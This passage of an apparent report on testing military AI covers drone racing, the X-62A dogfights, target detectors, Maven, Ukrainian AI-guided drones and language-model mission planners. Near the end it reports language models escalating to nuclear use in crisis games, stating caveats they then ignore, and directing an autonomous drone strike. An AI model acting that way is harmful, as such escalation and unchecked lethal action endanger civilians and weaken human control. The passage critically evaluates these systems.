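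Delft's drone beat three champion human pilots in the knockout, but the official results do not show by what margin. The drone finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and the results give no finishing time for either opponent. In the final, they give no time for the pilot or the drone. Two of the pilots recorded times between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in four other heats. In three of those heats the opposing drone has no time, so the pilot may have been able to fly cautiously. The Delft drone was probably faster than the pilots, who may have failed to finish because they were trying to keep up with it.

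Human pilots won heats against the drones of three other teams, so the result is evidence about one system on one track. The time trial also counted only each team's fastest run in 15 minutes, so a crash did little harm to a team's result, whereas a commander who launches a weapon has to deal with the consequences of every attempt.

### What went wrong, and what the team fixed

Hard flying produced faults that had not appeared in simulation. Sharp turns and vibration pushed the accelerometers past their measuring limit, and their readings became wildly wrong. The position estimate then drifted and the drone crashed, usually while flying through an upper gate and diving back through the one below. The team added a check that compares each reading with the acceleration that a model of the drone predicts, and uses the prediction when the two differ too much. The policy that won the time trial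 crashed on two of its four flights without this check and on none of its three flights with it.

The camera also failed because its cables bent under heavy acceleration and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images damaged, because the gate network detected no gates in the damaged areas and further checks rejected implausible positions. On the worst flight, it covered more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

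In both cases, the drone relied heavily on hand-written checks to stay in the air. A tester who examined only the two networks would have missed the cables and much of what made the drone reliable.

### Why a race is easier than combat

The gates were identical, did not move and were not hidden, and the team knew in advance where each one was. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their vision software depends heavily on the gates being rectangular, whereas people adapt to new shapes without training. A drone in combat has no map of its targets, and the people it is looking for try to hide from it or mislead it. The hall also kept out rain, gusts and low sun, and there was no jamming.

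The Delft drone could not detect other aircraft, which did not matter in the races against humans. In a race between four drones, it caught up with a slower one and flew into it, finishing third. The researchers recognise that such fast flight has military uses, both offensive and defensive, though they hope that most uses will be civilian. They demonstrated human-level performance, and probably better, at flying a known course quickly, a task that does not require deciding whether the object ahead is a lawful target.

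### The X-62A

Learned policies also flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 in DARPA's follow-on programme. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the aircraft made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an official Air Force account, adds that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing. Kohler does not say how many of the changes affected the learned policies, but the aircraft's software was very different by September, so the flights cannot count as 21 trials of one system.

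In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. The policies also had to stay within limits that had not applied in the simulated contest. DefenseScoop quotes the Department of Defense as saying that the team developed ways to train and test policies for compliance with combat training rules and collision avoidance.

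Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, which leaves open whether they had to on other flights.

The department had not told DefenseScoop whether the AI beat the human pilot. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not make clear whether he meant real flights, simulated ones or both, and his remark about the test's structure heavily qualifies the claim. He attributed the AI's advantage to speed, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and the AI takes a microsecond. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the AlphaDogfight winner, which adjusted its controls only about ten times a second.

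The missing score matters less because winning was not the purpose. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was the problem to solve so that the team could start testing AI in the air. The flights are good evidence that a learned policy can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft under supervision, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether it fights as well as a person.

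Until recently, the X-62A's AI worked with simulated target data. In April 2026 it used a live infrared sensor, which detects an aircraft by its heat. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the AI carried out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. This is an advance on the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the AI had exact data, because an infrared sensor measures a target's direction much better than its distance and can lose the target altogether.

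The figure of 27 comes from Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the AI and the sensor. The Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), confirms that AI used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, but doesn't give the number of intercepts. Lockheed Martin did not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. It also did not describe how the T-38 manoeuvred. An intercept in these tests meant flying into a tactical position without taking a shot. A photograph in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) shows two people leaving for one of the test missions, so people were probably aboard, but none of these accounts states whether they had to take over.

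### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032. Some of them fly with Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes how engineers prepared Hivemind for one of these jets, the YFQ-44A. They first ran the software with a simulated aircraft, then connected real aircraft hardware to the simulation. Testing with real hardware can reveal timing and data-rate faults before a flight. Hivemind first flew the jet on 24 February 2026, according to FlightGlobal.

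In October an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad instructions from the air, and the jet's software determined how to carry them out. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* notes that the combat tasks were simulated. On 10 November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several of the jets in formation for the first time. The jets also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the flight to 26 October and adds that Shield AI did not disclose the number or models of the aircraft.

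Public accounts of these flights do not establish how much of Hivemind is learned, so the flights may not show further progress in machine learning. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) distinguishes mission autonomy, the tactical decisions that Hivemind makes, from platform autonomy, the separate software that keeps the jet stable. Bradley, a former F-16 pilot who works for Shield AI, calls Hivemind an "AI pilot" but does not say which of its decisions come from a trained network.

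There are good reasons to think that some of Hivemind's functions are learned. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, as Janes reports, and Hivemind flew the X-62A in dogfighting exercises. Contrary Research's *Shield AI*, an investor's profile of the company, describes a mixture of reinforcement learning and algorithms for planning, mapping and estimating position. That mixture would resemble the Delft drone's. But engineers can program formation flying by hand, so the October flight isn't evidence that a network learned it. A reviewer should ask Shield AI for a list of functions and the method behind each one, because a reviewer could learn little about the function that chooses a target from a single percentage for the whole product.

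Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News. Engineers could then fix faults sooner, but they would have only one night to check whether a fix had caused new ones.

### Questions for a flight demonstration

A demonstration in a real aircraft can still be largely simulated. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, describes a Navy test in which Hivemind flew two real jets together with a virtual F/A-18 against two simulated enemy aircraft. Mixing real and simulated aircraft is sensible because it costs less than flying five jets and reduces the risk of collision. The engines, airflow and onboard computers were real, so the test could expose errors in how the developers had modelled them. But the simulated enemies could do only what someone had programmed. Reviewers should therefore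 ask separately whether the aircraft, the sensor data, the target, the opponent's tactics and the weapons were live.

They should also ask who was standing by, what those people could do, and how the testers counted an intervention. In the interception trials, pilots took over at the end of successful runs to prevent a real collision. In the X-62A dogfights, a safety pilot switching off the AI would have been a sign of trouble, yet the two would look the same in a bare count of interventions. The human role in the attack also matters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon from one of these jets, so a successful flight does not test software making that decision.

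Reports on flight tests most often omit how many attempts were made, how many runs were aborted, the starting positions, and how many times the software changed between flights. Secrecy can be a legitimate reason for leaving these out, and Lockheed Martin says the infrared data in its tests were classified. An official reviewer with clearance can insist on seeing the missing figures. A legislator or reporter without clearance should not assume that a missing failure count means there were no failures.

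## Recognising targets with machine vision

Unlike the gates in Abu Dhabi, military vehicles come in many shapes and often share the road with civilian traffic. A detector is a neural network that marks where objects are in an image and labels each one, for example as "tank" or "lorry". Detectors now run on cheap attack drones in Ukraine and in the Pentagon's Maven platform. Their makers and users often describe their performance with a single percentage, which could refer to any of several different things.

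### How a detector learns

To train a detector, people draw a box around every relevant object in thousands of images and give each box a label. Training then works as it did for the cat pictures, except that the network has to match the boxes as well as the labels. Anything outside the boxes counts as background, so if the labellers miss a tank under a tree, training makes the network slightly more likely to miss the next one.

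The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a team called Avengers in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence organised the labelling. Volunteers and companies helped, so the team wrote common rules. Its first images came from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along those roads, the models trained on these images lost much of their value. The team then had to work with drone footage, in which the same vehicle could appear at any size and from any angle.

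Avengers also keeps a separate set of images for testing. For a particular Russian tank, this set includes pictures of it in different paint colours, under camouflage, in bushes or beneath an anti-drone net. Testing on separate images matters because a network can score well on its training images by relying on details that don't help identify the tank elsewhere, such as the mud of one field. Testers should check whether the test images came from different flights, places and seasons than the training images, because two frames taken a second apart in one video are separate files but almost the same picture.

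### Confidence scores and thresholds

A detector gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means a 90 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if about 90 in 100 boxes with that score contain tanks. Scores that pass this check are *calibrated* for the images used in it. They may not be calibrated for images from another place, and neural networks often give scores that are too high.

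The score also depends on which labels the network has. Just as the cat detector may score a fox as a cat, a network with labels only for tanks, lorries and cars may give a combine harvester a high score for "tank". Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst who spoke to UNN, describes the software as comparing the camera's picture with stored examples, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A trained network does not store the pictures, but he is right about the result, because the closest match can still be a bad one. The score does not include the chance that the tank belongs to the enemy or that its crew is trying to surrender.

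Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. Suppose 2,000 vehicles use a road and 100 of them are military. The numbers in this table are invented, but any detector shows the same pattern.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged (of 100) | Civilian vehicles flagged (of 1,900) | Total alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 380 (20%) | 478 | 21% |
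| Middle | 90 | 95 (5%) | 185 | 49% |
| High | 60 | 19 (1%) | 79 | 76% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more targets. Improving the detector itself would mean reducing both kinds of error at once. A seller could truthfully advertise this product as finding 98 per cent of military vehicles, and also as flagging only 1 per cent of civilian ones, even though no single threshold achieves both. Reviewers should ask for both error rates at the threshold the weapon will use, and ask who can change that threshold.

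### When half the alerts are wrong

At the middle setting, the detector catches 90 per cent of military vehicles and flags only 5 per cent of civilian ones. Yet slightly more than half its alerts are wrong, because only 1 vehicle in 20 on this road is military. The imaginary tank recogniser had the same problem among civilian cars. Odds make it easy to work out for any detector and any road:

odds that an alert is right = odds before the alert × (share of military vehicles flagged ÷ share of civilian vehicles flagged)

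On this road, the odds that a vehicle is military are 1 to 19 before an alert. An alert multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which makes them 18 to 19, a probability of about 49 per cent. The starting odds depend on where the detector is used. In a city where 1 vehicle in 1,000 is military, the same detector, with the same factor of 18, would be right in fewer than 2 alerts out of 100.

By the same formula, for 95 per cent of alerts on the original road to be right, an alert would have to raise the odds that a vehicle is military from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. A detector that still caught 90 per cent of military vehicles could flag no more than about 1 in 400 civilian vehicles.

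A second check can multiply the odds again, but only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the detector's. A lorry carrying pipes may look like a rocket launcher to both the network and an analyst who sees the same blurred image. A different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted radio message, is less likely to be wrong in the same way.

It is not always clear what a published error rate is a percentage of. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that uses machine learning to detect drones and missiles by their sound. If 1.6 per cent of all the cars, birds and voices the microphones pick up triggered an alert, operators would have too many false alarms to handle. The figure more probably means that 1.6 per cent of alerts are false, which is a much better result.

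### Detecting, classifying, tracking and choosing

*Detecting* an object means noticing that something is there, *classifying* it means deciding what kind of thing it is, and *tracking* it means following it from one image to the next. *Choosing a target* means deciding to attack the object, which requires information that the other three tasks do not supply.

A system can do one of these tasks well and fail at another. Manson described some early failures in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Maven's first detectors, sent to Somalia in 2017, assessed each video frame separately. They might mark an object in one frame and not in the next, so the marks flickered, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. Later, on small uncrewed boats, spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Tracking can also fail without visibly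 stopping. If a lorry drives behind some trees and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the wrong lorry even though the label "lorry" is still correct.

The Hornet, an attack drone from an American-Ukrainian project led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, uses colours to show some of these differences on the operator's screen. According to Forsal.pl's Polish article *Kijów demoluje logistykę Rosjan. To sprawka "Hornetów"* (2026), the software marks possible targets in green, objects that someone has already pointed out or selected in purple, and the object the operator has chosen to attack in red. The drone then steers itself to the red one.

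American targeting exercises separate the tasks even further. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps use Maven to find, identify and locate possible targets. They then narrow these down to the lawful ones, rank them and assign them to units that can fire. Identifying a target is a separate step from judging whether it is lawful, and a high score for identification is not evidence about legality.

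### Hit rates in Ukraine

In her CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimates that manually flown attack drones succeed around 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and that autonomous navigation raises this to around 70 to 80 per cent. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance. Her figures are informed estimates, not results from a trial in which both kinds of drone flew against the same targets under the same jamming.

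The size of the gain depends heavily on the pilot. Operators at the front told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Guidance that succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time is 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful as those skilled pilots. The report's summary says that autonomy makes success three to four times more likely, although going from 10 to 70 per cent would be a sevenfold gain. The ranges are too rough for precise comparisons, but even the smallest gain would be useful to an army short of trained pilots.

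Success here means hitting within what operators call a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily a spot where the explosion does much damage. The success rate also depends on which flights count as attempts. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, jamming brings down 30 on the way, and 53 of the other 70 hit. The success rate is 76 per cent among drones that reached the target area, but 53 per cent among all those launched.

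Few drones had such software at the time. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about half a per cent of that year's production. If the first ones went to the best units, or flew the missions that suited them best, the hit rate would probably fall as more units received them.

The 70 to 80 per cent measures how often drones hit their targets, not how well they recognise them. The guidance takes over only after the operator has confirmed a target, so if the operator mistook a civilian van for a military one and the drone hit it, the flight would count as a success. At the CSIS event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* in May 2025, Bondar said that AI on drones mainly serves to overcome jamming and false navigation signals.

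### AI-guided strikes in 2026

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in September 2026 that hits from AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It released the figure with the results of guidance trials, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), but gave no starting number. Hits could rise tenfold with no change in accuracy if the army launched ten times as many drones. The figure is therefore good evidence of wider use, but it doesn't show how often the software picks out the wrong object. The ministry says a human makes the decision to strike.

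The Hornet accounts for some of this growth. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counted 41 Ukrainian medium-range drone strikes, up to 100 kilometres behind the front, in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March. Forsal.pl reports that a journalist at the German newspaper *Bild* credits the newest Hornets with the campaign's success. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, according to 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026). A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in ERR's Estonian report *Ukraina hoiab odavate droonide abil vaenlase tagalat surve all* says his unit saw results immediately when it began attacking targets 30 to 40 kilometres behind the front.

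Accounts differ on how much the Hornet's operator decides. The *Bild* journalist describes the operator picking the target from a live picture. But Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the military targets they find. Teslova (2026), who reports his remarks, adds that the drone was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Both descriptions may be right, for different missions. If the drone can do what Brown describes, it counts as an autonomous weapon system under the Geneva understanding on capabilities.

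The Hornet's developers reportedly trained it to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, including tankers. This describes the aim of the training but gives no error rate. The roads around occupied Donetsk carry both kinds of traffic, so a large share of alerts could be wrong even with a good detector.

Reports about Russian drones are less favourable. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, another American think tank, says their automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). In a fuller December 2026 account on the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, he says it often produces many false positives and, to prevent civilian deaths, should never be used without a human. Russia is nevertheless using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, and some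 of these drones act fully autonomously.

Lee gives no error rate, and outsiders can see only part of what Russia does. A Ukrainian air force colonel quoted in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* says that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can recognise and track targets, but admits it is hard to assess how much Russia uses AI. Still, Lee's warning is what one would expect from the arithmetic in a city, where almost every vehicle is civilian, so it is not good evidence that Russian detectors are worse than Ukrainian ones. Experts told UNN that both countries' drones work on similar principles, so a Hornet searching a busy city street would probably make many mistakes too.

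### People and machines on the same task

In the clearest published comparison with people, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the report, adds that Maven's training images came largely from deserts and that it did worse in other surroundings.

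By that measure, Maven had not reached human-level performance. But "correct" rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates for both Maven and the humans. Lowering the threshold of the invented detector in the table, for example, raises the share of military vehicles it finds from 60 to 90 per cent. The Maven result is also nearly three years old, and developers have since had far more combat footage to train on, so it is weak evidence about the detectors of December 2026.

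Maven's accuracy varied widely from place to place. The Economist reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Long after Maven went into use there, it still made ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it examined, or about 1,000 in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that American staff passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine on their busiest day. People must therefore have discarded a great many of Maven's detections.

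Early demonstrations had been much easier. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first exercise in the series, late that year, which used an inflatable tank in the open as the target. On a battlefield an inflatable tank is a decoy, so identifying one as a target would be a mistake.

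Maven did beat people in speed and attention. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. These are good reasons to run a detector alongside an analyst, but somebody picked both cases because they were striking. Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections in that same early period were wrong. A detector that marks nearly everything will find hidden people, but it will also produce many false detections.

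Newer figures mostly measure speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. People still check the labels and select the targets. The figure shows how fast that process has become, but judging its accuracy would require knowing how many targets were correctly identified.

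Recognition on board American drones has gone less well. In a March 2026 interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson said it had not been successful so far (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). In 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Planners reportedly accept more errors at sea because they assume civilian ships would have left the area. In effect, they choose a low threshold for identifying targets because they expect a small share of the objects to be civilian. This is sensible if civilian ships have left, but it endangers any that remain, such as a ferry.

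### A chosen target and a lawful one

A drone that follows a lorry its pilot selected has a well-defined task. Observers can check afterwards whether it hit that lorry, and engineers can use the result to improve the software. Whether the attack was lawful depends on facts that may not appear in any image: what the lorry was carrying, who was inside, and how the expected harm to civilians compared with the expected military gain.

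More training pictures cannot teach a network to distinguish between objects that look identical. If two fuel tankers look the same, but one supplies an armoured brigade and the other a hospital, the network has to classify them the same way. People labelling the pictures could not tell from them which tanker was a lawful target either. Other information, such as a record of where each tanker had been, could separate the two. The result would then depend on how complete and up to date the record was, which image recognition accuracy does not measure.

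People are even harder to recognise. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and follow people automatically but do not fire by themselves. In Digi24's *Dronele care vânează soldați*, a Romanian account of a 2025 BBC report, a DevDroid employee says the software might not be able to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, because they may wear the same uniform. The company could switch on automatic firing but wants more experience first. A surrendering soldier may also look much like any other until he raises his hands, and a wounded man on the ground may look like one taking cover.

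People can also misidentify targets without AI. During the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if drone cameras had been equipped with AI sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but the shepherd case makes it plausible that a detector would sometimes notice a civilian in time.

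Using a detector to stop an attack is much easier to justify than using it to start one. To hold fire, the software only has to detect an unexpected person, without working out who the person is. A false alarm then usually causes a delay or a missed opportunity, so a low alert threshold makes sense. When an alert leads to an attack, a false alarm can kill someone. Reviewers should find out whether an alert stops or starts an attack in the weapon they are reviewing before deciding what error rate to accept.

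## Planning missions and directing groups of machines with language models

After a detector has found the vehicles in a valley, somebody still has to decide which to attack, with what weapon and by what route. Armed forces now use language models for parts of this work, and at least one company has let a language model direct an armed drone. A plan is harder to evaluate than an image label because two competent officers can write different but correct plans for the same mission.

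### From an order to a plan

A language model works by continuing a text. Its input is the order, plus any instructions and documents the developers have attached. The network calculates a probability for every possible next word, ordinary software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A 500-word plan takes at least 500 of these steps.

A language model's training text does not include how much fuel a particular drone has left. Developers therefore connect the model to tools, which are conventional programs that look up data or calculate a route. The model's input describes each tool and the format for requesting it. When a request in that format appears in the output, a controlling program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Engineers call a model that works through a task this way an agent.

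Agents can also hand work to other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) describes teams in which a managing agent reads the whole task, splits it into parts and assigns each part to another agent. Each agent works only from its own conversation and whatever the manager passes on or leaves in shared files. If an agent managing a military plan left a hospital out of its instructions, every other agent might work without that information.

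In Maven, language models mostly assist staff. CSIS describes analysts asking them questions in ordinary language and using them to find patterns over time in thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the software list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the software can draw up a new list from the damage reports within minutes.

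### Why the same order can give different plans

The software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose a plan depends on 20 choices, and at each one the model gives one option a probability of 95 per cent and another 5 per cent. Two runs agree on any single choice with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on all 20 with probability 0.905²⁰, or about 14 per cent. An early difference can also change the rest of the plan, because an approach from the north may need different aircraft and timings from an approach from the south.

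Developers can remove the deliberate randomness from a language model's output by making it always choose the most likely next word. Even then, a slightly reworded order may still produce a different plan.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by asking eight language models the same questions five times each. In crisis scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of these questions, with individual models ranging from 25 to 72 per cent. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs only 44 per cent of the time. More worryingly, on 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear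 in others. Some of the variation may come from shuffling the order of the options between runs, although position had little effect overall in these scenarios.

Variation in a model's answers is useful to a planner who wants ten different ideas, but dangerous when a planner asks once and treats the answer as the software's settled recommendation. Testers should run the same order many times and count how often the recommendation changes to a different kind of action. They should not reward consistency for its own sake, because Gemini, the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

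A well-written plan from an officer is some evidence of careful thought, because the officer had to do much of the thinking to write it. But language models learn to write from so many examples that they can convincingly justify a poor decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play national leaders in nuclear crises and write out their reasoning before each move. In one turn, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalating, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 accurately described its own forecasting weaknesses but kept making the same mistakes. Reviewers can use a model's explanation to find claims worth checking, but a sensible caveat in the explanation is no evidence that the caveat affected the plan.

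### What crisis games can show

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran five language models through a simulated 14-day crisis in which eight agents, each playing a country, chose among 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

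Payne's 21 games used newer models. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 per cent of its games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17 per cent (apparently one in six) of those without. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

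In Jensen and colleagues' study, none of the eight models, which also included GPT-5.2, recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of crisis answers, although they recommended either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn gives a 28 per cent chance of at least one nuclear use over 16 turns. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played leaders in a contest that always produced a winner, and the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to represent accidents, whereas Jensen's models answered a single question as advisers. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a language model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

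These studies are more useful for finding out what changes a model's advice. In Jensen's scenarios, models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A change caused by language is much harder to justify, yet *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Anyone testing a planning tool can vary the deadline, the country and the language in the same way.

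The games have no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to human experts. Fixed options also exclude responses a good adviser might give, such as asking for more information. When the researchers repeated some crisis questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

The results also apply only to the model versions tested. CSIS reports that, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and that Anthropic is challenging this in court. If another model replaces Claude in Maven, testers will have to start again, because models that gave similar answers in one of Jensen's domains often differed in another.

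### Software against planning staff

The US Air Force has compared planning software with military staff in a series of experiments called DASH. Both produced courses of action, which are proposed ways of carrying out a mission with the forces available.

| | Task | Staff | Software | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software "on par" with staff |
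| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Plan strikes, move aircraft to other bases, protect a drifting ship and similar problems | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Staff 48%, best tool 97% |

In DASH 2, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. The software wrote plans about 400 times faster than the staff, by a calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), but the general who described the results said that not all of its plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a subtle fault, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. An official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as "on par" with the staff, which is compatible with the general's description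 if the staff also made many mistakes.

DASH 3 suggests that the software planned better than the staff. Fewer than half of the staff's plans met the organisers' standard of "viable and tactically valid". But the organisers compared the best of several tools with the staff as a whole, which favours the software. They also gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

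Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the company behind the best tool had reworked all of the spreadsheets and text into a form the software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to do that work first, and the planning time should include it. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of the DASH 2 example. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people announced effects such as closed airfields by hand.

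Neither account of DASH 3 explains who judged the plans, how many they judged or whether they knew which ones came from software. The accounts also do not identify which tools used language models, so the 97 per cent figure is evidence about planning software in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. The Air Force held another round in 2026, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no new comparison with unaided staff.

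Tools that write plans faster also give planners more to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. A planner who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them, so a tool that offered only three good plans might save more time.

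### Scout AI's test

In a demonstration it made public in February 2026, the American start-up Scout AI used language models to plan an attack and direct the machines that carried it out (Jacobs, *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*). Someone entered an order into the company's software at a site in central California. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, or connection strengths, planned the mission and passed parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. Those models sent commands to the software that controlled the machines. The vehicle moved into position and released the drones, one of which found an unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge. Nobody intervened during the attack, so the system met the definition used for autonomous weapon systems.

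Scout AI (2026) says it used real hardware, without a script or manual control. But people had already chosen the machines, the test site and the truck, written the order, and defined the rules under which the software could attack. Jacobs does not report how precisely the order described the truck or its location. If the order gave the location, the software had a much easier task than picking out an enemy truck on a busy road.

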